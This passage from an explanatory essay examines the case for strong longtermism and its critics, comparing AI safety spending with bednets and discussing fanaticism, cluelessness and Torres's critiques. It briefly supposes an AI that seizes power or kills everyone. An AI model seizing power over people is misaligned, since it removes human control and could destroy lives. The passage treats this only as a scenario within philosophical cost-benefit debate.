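and $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.01 lives, fewer than bednets do. Greaves and MacAskill reply that moral philosophers almost all reject such discounting. Economists are more divided, and in one survey of specialists 38 per cent agreed with a zero rate.

A constant risk of extinction shrinks the sum in the same way, without relying on any controversial ethical assumption. At Thorstad's 20 per cent a century, and with ten billion people in each, surviving this century is worth 50 billion lives. With the 2021 inputs, $100 for AI safety saves 0.05 lives. This is twice the figure for bednets, but the argument works only if it is many times larger.

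Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) models a more general kind of decay. Suppose we put the world into a better lasting state. In every later year there is some chance, r, that an outside event wipes out the difference we made, for instance because a different catastrophe destroys the civilisation we saved. If a surviving civilisation produces the same value every year, the expected gain is proportional to 1/r. If it spreads through space in all directions, the value it produces each year grows roughly with the cube of time and the expected gain is proportional to 1/r⁴, so dividing r by ten makes the gain ten thousand times larger. For someone who simply maximises expected value, the case for longtermism looks robust, since even a small chance that r is tiny and we can settle space accounts for most of the expected gain. On some prominent views about the future,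 however, the case depends heavily on those small chances.

### Does the AI argument survive other population ethics?

Greaves and MacAskill concede that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about population. They believe the case for reducing risks from AI avoids this problem, because many people or other conscious beings will exist whatever happens. An AI that seized power might fill the galaxy with other AIs, whose lives could go well or badly. A dictator who used AI to make his ideology permanent might want a great many human followers. Improving the lives in such a future seems good on nearly any view, including the view that humanity's survival would be bad overall.

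The claim mostly holds for futures of this kind. The people in the better future would be different individuals from those in the worse one, so the narrowest person-affecting views provide no way to compare the two. But those views also fail to explain what is wrong with using up resources in Parfit's example, so Greaves and MacAskill reasonably set them aside.

The claim does not hold for an AI that kills everyone and leaves nothing conscious behind, because that is a form of extinction. The 0.1 per cent covers both sorts of catastrophe, so a reader with a person-affecting view cannot use the AI figures unchanged. Suppose one AI catastrophe in a hundred would leave a huge population whose losses were as bad as extinction is on the total view. On the lowest estimate, $100 would still do as much good as saving one life, forty times as much as the same money does when spent on bednets. But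 that estimate assumes no chance that machines are conscious, so the huge population would have to be human. For a reader who combines a person-affecting view with the lowest estimate, the remaining reason to fund AI safety is therefore the risk of permanent dictatorship, which excludes most of what people fear from a machine takeover.

### Cluelessness

All these figures depend on the assumption that attempts to help the far future are more likely to help than to harm. Beckstead shows that such an assumption can be fragile. He calculates that speeding up development by one year might add a hundred expected years of civilisation by shortening the period in which nuclear war could destroy us, but he accepts that someone else might calculate a loss of a hundred years.

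One of several worries Greaves and MacAskill distinguish is that even a shopping trip changes which people will exist centuries from now. But we have no reason to expect those effects to be good rather than bad, so they plausibly cancel out in expectation. Spending on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and they think it too pessimistic to say that it is no more likely to succeed than to make things worse.

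They give more attention to considerations that nobody has thought of yet. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity by force, having no idea that science would matter. Greaves and MacAskill answer that we can include "everything I haven't thought of" among the possibilities and still do the best we can with our present information. This defends the method but gives little reassurance about the result, since the medieval longtermist could have said the same.

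Another worry is that the evidence may support only a range of probabilities. If the range includes probabilities on which AI work does less good than bednets, strong longtermism is not clearly true. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any reasonable range is that wide, though they are less sure of this than of their best guess. On their numbers, the size of the effect is a smaller problem than its direction. If backfires cancelled nine-tenths of the benefit, the lowest estimate would still give ten lives per $100, but if backfires were slightly more common than successes, the spending would do harm.

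### Fanaticism

Greaves and MacAskill say that one assumption *may* be essential, namely that tiny probabilities count in proportion to their size. Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, yet if you take it, a thousand people will almost certainly die for nothing. Fanaticism is the willingness to take such gambles however small the chance, provided that the prize is big enough. (Beckstead calls this recklessness and keeps "fanaticism" for infinite prizes.)

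Refusing also leads to problems, as Beckstead shows with a story about a deathbed. You hold a ticket that gives you a 99.99 per cent chance of another happy year of life. The devil offers to multiply the years by ten if you accept a chance of winning that is 0.01 per cent lower, and then keeps repeating the offer. Each trade looks excellent. Beckstead says that after 10,000 trades your chance is about one in 20,000. It is actually about 37 per cent, and reaching his figure takes roughly 100,000 trades, but the paradox remains. Either you trade a near-certain good for almost no chance of a vast one, or at some point you turn down an enormous improvement because of a minute difference in probability, or your preferences are circular.

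Turning down the improvement requires something like a cap on value, and this distorts other choices. Suppose that 10 trillion happy years is close to the cap. Then a coin toss that gives you 10 trillion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails is better than one that gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. Beckstead has no solution, but he recommends using his four premises when the stakes are finite and a capped theory if infinite value ever conflicts with finite value. He admits that this combination is inconsistent.

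In a 2020 paper, Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that theories which avoid fanaticism also make the ranking of options depend on events the choice cannot affect. Greaves and MacAskill take this as a sign that avoiding fanaticism may require giving up too much. They still regard the concern about fanaticism as one of the most likely reasons for their argument to fail, but they tentatively conclude that it does not defeat the argument.

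Greaves and MacAskill also answer the worry about fanaticism by arguing that the probabilities are not so small. People wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, a trip with about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and they estimate that $1 billion for AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by ten times as much, or one in 100,000. This defence works for AI but not for their other examples. On their inputs, $250 billion for pandemic preparedness lowers the risk of extinction by about one in 2.2 million, and finding the remaining large asteroids lowers it by about one in 300 billion. The defence also works only for society as a whole, because a $10,000 donation to AI safety lowers the risk by one in ten billion. Greaves and MacAskill accept that this may be too small for anyone who takes fanaticism seriously as a problem.

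The estimate of 10^24 future people adds more small probabilities because it depends on space settlement or digital minds. The lowest estimate doesn't add them, and only AI passes with that estimate too. So a society that ignored all chances below one in a million could accept the case for AI safety, if it accepted the 2021 inputs, but not the general case for reducing extinction risk.

### From what is best to what we ought to do

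Beckstead made claims only about what is good, but Greaves and MacAskill also defend *deontic* strong longtermism, on which we ought to choose options that are near-best for the far future. They argue that we ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint (such as a ban on torture) rules it out, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. This argument doesn't assume that we must always do what is best. They think that today's most important decisions meet all three conditions. For instance, donors who have already decided how much to give lose little by choosing a different charity.

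In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen had attacked a stronger principle from Greaves and MacAskill's earlier work, that high stakes tend to make constraints and personal prerogatives insignificant. Their 2021 premise is more cautious because it applies only where the constraints are absent and the sacrifices are small. But it still faces Mogensen's objection from the non-identity problem, that it is unclear whether we owe it to anyone to bring about better-off people instead of different, worse-off ones. Greaves and MacAskill answer that the same reasoning would excuse us from acting on climate change, because most of its victims are not yet born and who they will be depends on which policies we choose.

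Non-aggregationists object that tiny benefits to individuals do not add up to a duty, however many people receive them. If $4,000 worth of bednets protects 2,000 children and saves one of them, each child's chance of dying falls by one in 2,000. The same money spent on AI safety improves each future person's prospects by one in 25 billion. On this view, the children have serious claims and future people have almost none, even if there will be 10^14 or 10^24 of them.

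Greaves and MacAskill reply that this proves too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote, would make only a minute difference to any other person, yet in at least some such cases people are plainly obliged to act. They make a large concession in a note, admitting that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. The beneficiaries of bednets are mostly unidentified too, but they can still have much stronger individual claims than anyone in the far future, and the soldier and the voter do not have to forgo helping such people.

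### The published chapter and its neighbours

The paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). It still defends both the axiological and the deontic thesis, but several other contributors raise objections. Charlotte Unruh argues against a moral duty to make the future go best, and Emma Curran considers the complaints that future people could bring against us, where the non-aggregationist objection is strongest. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard models of population. Their chapter is relevant to the 2021 comparison, whose bednet figure omits the nets' effects on later generations.

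Greaves co-wrote the most useful reply with Tarsney. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* argues that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, which concerns a few risks and a few decisions at present levels of spending. Under an expansive longtermism, effects on the far future would determine the best option in nearly all choices, even after the world had invested heavily in protecting it. Greaves and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which version is more plausible. The 2021 figures fit the minimal version better, since on the most cautious estimate only one item on the list did more good than bednets, partly because hardly anyone was funding it.

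## 2021 to 2026: How critics use these texts, and what the texts say

Greaves and Tarsney ask how many decisions longtermism should settle. Longtermism's best-known critics worry more about how it affects people who believe it, and they rely heavily on a few sentences by Bostrom, Beckstead, Greaves and MacAskill. Émile P. Torres, an intellectual historian and former longtermist, quoted most of these sentences in 2021, in an essay for Aeon and in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in the magazine Current Affairs.

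### "Mere ripples"

Bostrom's 2013 paper includes a graph of world population over the past century, and he remarks in the caption that the 1918 flu, the two world wars and the Holocaust hardly show. Critics take this as belittling atrocities. Bostrom's point is that such a graph doesn't show what matters about an existential catastrophe, which is especially bad because it destroys the future, not because of the dip it would leave in the curve. A reader can accept this point and still find the Holocaust a callous choice of example.

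Torres relies more on an older remark. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, lists wars, epidemics and earthquakes and calls even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He is explaining why people are badly prepared for existential risks. Societies learned to manage wars and plagues by trial and error, but nobody can learn that way from a disaster that ends everything. Torres quotes the remark fairly, including where Bostrom acknowledges that these events were tragic for the people affected, but leaves out an earlier passage in which Bostrom says that a disaster is not acceptable just because it is "endurable". His example is a ten-year Nazi-style Reich, which he calls "extremely horrible".

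Torres also quotes a later paper in which Bostrom calls a recoverable collapse of civilisation "a small misstep for mankind". *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, a reply to both of Torres's essays, quotes the next sentence, where Bostrom says that perhaps we should regard both collapse and existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". The reply also restores the words "for standard utilitarians" to Bostrom's line about priorities one to four, which Torres quotes without them.

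So the charge of indifference fails. But right after the "ripples" remark, Bostrom adds two claims that are easier to attack. The first is that these events have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness. This is roughly right as arithmetic, since the Second World War killed perhaps 70 million of the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived, but many people deny that an atrocity's share of all suffering measures how much it matters. The second is that these events have not determined humanity's long-term fate. This is doubtful even on Bostrom's terms, because he dates the first man-made existential risk to the first test of an atomic bomb, which was a product of that war.

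Some defenders of longtermism concede some of the criticisms. In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Belfield (2021) grants that many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but argues that newer works, above all Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, do not face the same problems.

### Lives in rich and poor countries

On page 11 of his thesis, Beckstead writes that saving a life in a rich country now seems to him "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal". He argues that rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more, so saving a life there may do more for later generations. He says the two lives are about equally important by ordinary humanitarian standards.

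Torres quotes the whole passage, including the final clause, but introduces it as a claim that we should "care more about people in rich countries". This misreads Beckstead, who ranks the two rescues by their effects on third parties, not by whose life is worth more. Torres then says that Greaves has endorsed the same view. But in the interview Torres quotes, Greaves says only that something else may do even more good than transferring money to the global poor, which is not a preference for the rich.

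Torres also charges that the passage supports white supremacy in the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley's sense, meaning a system in which white people hold most of the power and resources, whatever anyone's attitudes. This charge can hold even if Beckstead is not prejudiced, as long as people who followed his reasoning would direct help to those who already have more.

The reply to Torres points out that other things are not equal, because donations go further in poor countries. If saving a life costs $4,000 through a bednet programme and $1 million through a hospital in a rich country, saving the life in the rich country would have to do more than 250 times as much good overall for the hospital to be the better choice. The reply adds that Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to poverty charities while living on about $20,000 a year as a graduate student.

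But that answer applies only when people are spending money to save lives and the cost per life differs between countries. For an official who must send a fixed stock of vaccine to one of two countries, other things could well be equal, and Beckstead's reasoning then favours the richer country. The reply calls the passage an exploration without clear practical consequences, which is hard to reconcile with the thesis, where Beckstead uses it to illustrate why the question is practically significant. He sets aside justice and special obligations, so he is not telling the official what to do. Still, the critics are right that his argument can give priority to saving richer people.

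### The first hundred years

The 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper contains the sentence that critics quote most. They wrote that when evaluating actions, we can "in the first instance often simply ignore all the effects" of the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects are "little more than tie-breakers". The blog post *Against longtermism* takes this to mean that one should simply ignore the consequences of one's actions over that period. That reading leaves out "in the first instance" and "often", though the remark about tie-breakers nearly justifies it. The post *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* agrees that the claim is striking.

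In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill dropped the references to a thousand years and to tie-breakers. They now say only that, where their thesis holds, one can begin to identify the near-best options by looking at far-future effects alone. They add that they do not think the available near-future benefits are small in any absolute sense.

A short proof in their appendix shows why the shortcut works. It covers only options that do no net harm in the near future. Suppose that none of these does more than 10 units of good in the near future, and that the best of them for the far future does 100 units of good there. The best option overall is then worth at least 100, so an option that achieves 90 per cent of the best is worth at least 90. At most 10 of those units can come from the near future, so at least 80 must come from the far future. Someone who first looks for options worth at least 80 in the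 far future will therefore find every option that achieves 90 per cent of the best. Near-future effects still count towards the total and can decide between the options that pass.

Torres's Current Affairs essay appeared in July 2021, a month after the revision. It uses the new version's figure of a trillion lives per $100 but quotes the old version's sentence about ignoring effects. The quotation is accurate, but by then the sentence no longer described Greaves and MacAskill's position.

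However, the new wording does little for the causes Torres worries about. A donor who accepts the 2021 estimates will still choose AI safety over bednets. According to the reply to Torres, longtermists do care about climate change, but they give it fewer resources than AI or biosecurity, partly because so many other people already work on it.

### Violence and coercion

If the future could be so valuable, Torres asks, "What shouldn't we do to achieve this magnificent end?" Later, in the New Statesman, Torres says that a vision of infinite or astronomical value was central to utopian movements that became violent.

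Greaves and MacAskill take up this worry in a footnote. They consider whether strong longtermism would justify the guillotine if the French Revolution made the world more liberal and democratic in the long run. They answer no, for two reasons. First, moral constraints against such acts are absolute or nearly absolute, so a good expected outcome is not enough to override them. Second, there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

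Utilitarianism has no such constraints, so a strict utilitarian can use only the second reason, which holds "almost always" and so allows exceptions. Greaves and MacAskill's argument about duty applies only where no serious constraint stands in the way, so it gives no support to atrocities. It does not forbid them either, so the prohibition has to come from the rest of a person's morality. Bostrom's 2003 paper addresses utilitarians and leaves them to rely on their own judgement that massacres rarely bring about the promised future.

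Peter Singer, himself a utilitarian, put the worry more carefully in a syndicated column that ran at Common Dreams (2021) and in The Kathmandu Post as *The hinge of history* (2021). He credits Torres with the point that thinking in terms of existential risk can shrink present problems to almost nothing and provide a rationale for doing almost anything to survive. He does not accuse anyone now writing of condoning atrocities, but notes that Marx never imagined what regimes would do in his name. A footnote cannot resolve this worry, because Singer is concerned about followers who may not read it. He advises reducing the risk of extinction by means that also help people now and in the near future. Helping people escape poverty and get an education is good whether or not this century is decisive.

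Other critics are more concerned about surveillance. The Conversation's *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech obsessed long termism* accuses Bostrom of proposing that everyone permanently wear a "freedom tag" that monitors everything they do. The tag comes from a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in which Bostrom considers what might be necessary if technology made it easy for a few people to devastate civilisation. By devastation he means something like the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which people would want to prevent even if they cared nothing about the far future. He also discusses how such surveillance could go badly wrong. Maxipok is better evidence for the charge, since following it would mean accepting the authoritarian world government that MacAskill and Assadi describe.

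### Disputing the premises and disputing the influence

Some critics think the argument is wrong. Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at MIT, reviewed MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* for the Boston Review in 2022 and objected mainly to its population ethics. He defends the intuition that adding a happy person does not in itself make the world better. The astrophysicist Adam Becker disputes the empirical claims in *More Everything Forever* (2025), arguing that the space colonies and superintelligent machines Silicon Valley envisions are not plausible. If he is right about space and digital minds, the estimate of 10^24 future people fails, but Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of 10^14 is unaffected because it includes neither.

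Other critics think the argument has too much influence, whether or not it is sound. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field is tied too closely to one "techno-utopian" set of values that few people share, including total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They want more democratic ways of deciding which risks to study and accept. Alice Crary makes both kinds of objection in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), rejecting the consequentialist premises and criticising the institutions built on them.

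Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru make the broadest claim about influence. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, they argue that this set of ideologies motivates much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and has roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, introduces the paper. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that Torres treats people who hold one of these views as if they held them all, although effective altruists commonly worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists.

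There is good evidence that people associated with these texts have directed funding. Torres reports that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Elon Musk gave large sums to the institute Bostrom founded at Oxford, and that Musk gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn helped to found. Beckstead later oversaw tens of millions of dollars in grants to Bostrom's institute. Torres's claim that three colleagues abandoned joint projects under pressure from longtermists is harder to check.

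Evidence that the texts drive AI companies to build AGI is weaker. Bostrom argues in his 2003 paper that, for utilitarians, safety is worth millions of years of delay, which gives them little reason to race. The texts could still encourage someone to build AGI if they expect it to remove other dangers. Torres quotes Tallinn as saying that if we get AI right, the other risks become "much more manageable".

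### Worry about AI without future generations

A small network of longtermist donors and institutes paid for much of the early work on AI safety, and without them the field would probably have grown more slowly. This funding is also the best evidence that concern about AI depends on longtermism, but it doesn't establish that people need longtermist premises to worry about AI. Torres quotes Tallinn's guess that superintelligence could become an existential risk within "the next 10 or 50 years", soon enough that it could kill most people alive today.

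The worry is also older than the texts. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 1966 paper, published eighteen years before Parfit's book, in which the mathematician I. J. Good foresaw a machine that could design better machines and said humanity's prospects depended on its being docile enough to control. In the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system as loosely defined as AGI for safety, an objection that doesn't depend on how many people will live in the future.

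Recent public warnings do not appeal to future generations either. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn of the deaths of people now alive. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its signers included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Beckstead's four premises are unlikely to have persuaded them both, though some signers may have had longtermist reasons that they kept out of the text.

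Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make the fullest case for reducing existential risk for the sake of people alive today in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in the same 2025 Oxford collection as "The Case for Strong Longtermism". They use the cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to road safety. They estimate that the United States could spend less than $400 billion on measures that would lower the risk of existential catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million residents, that would save about 330,000 American lives in expectation, at roughly $1.2 million each. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million, so the spending would pass the test even if it reduced the risk by only a ninth as much, counting only Americans alive today. The 0.1-point figure is a judgement,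 but the longtermist calculations depend on judgements of the same kind.

For private donors the answer is less clear. On Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 inputs, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, and $1 billion spent on AI safety removes a hundredth of that, or one in 100,000. If every such catastrophe killed all eight billion people now alive, the spending would save 80,000 of them in expectation. That is 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of what bednets save. If the risk is 5 per cent and the money still removes a hundredth of it, $100 saves 0.4 lives, sixteen times as many as bednets. So, unlike a rich government, a donor who cares only about people now alive needs to think AI fairly dangerous before preferring AI safety to bednets.

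### Where the two arguments lead to different policies

Both arguments support safety research, testing powerful AI systems before release, and better defences against pandemics. Both can also support a pause of months or a few years, if researchers use the time to make AI much safer.

The cost-benefit and longtermist arguments justify different levels of spending. At $11.8 million per death, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth at most about $3.9 trillion to the United States. If 10^14 future people are counted, the same cut is worth 100 billion lives, and almost no sacrifice by the present generation would be too large. Shulman and Thornley see this as a reason for governments not to use the longtermist argument, because voters would never accept such sacrifices. They think a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would achieve most of the same reduction in risk.

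In Bostrom's models, a small cut in risk is worth months of delay when judged by the interests of people now alive, but millions of years on a total utilitarian view.

The difference is clearest with refuges. A shelter that kept a few thousand people alive through a nuclear winter or an engineered plague would save only a tiny share of the people alive today, so it does badly if only present lives count. For a longtermist it might be among the best things to build, because it could turn Parfit's third outcome into something like his second. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments could still fund some refuges if citizens are willing to pay a little for humanity's survival, which they might be for any of the reasons Scheffler lists.
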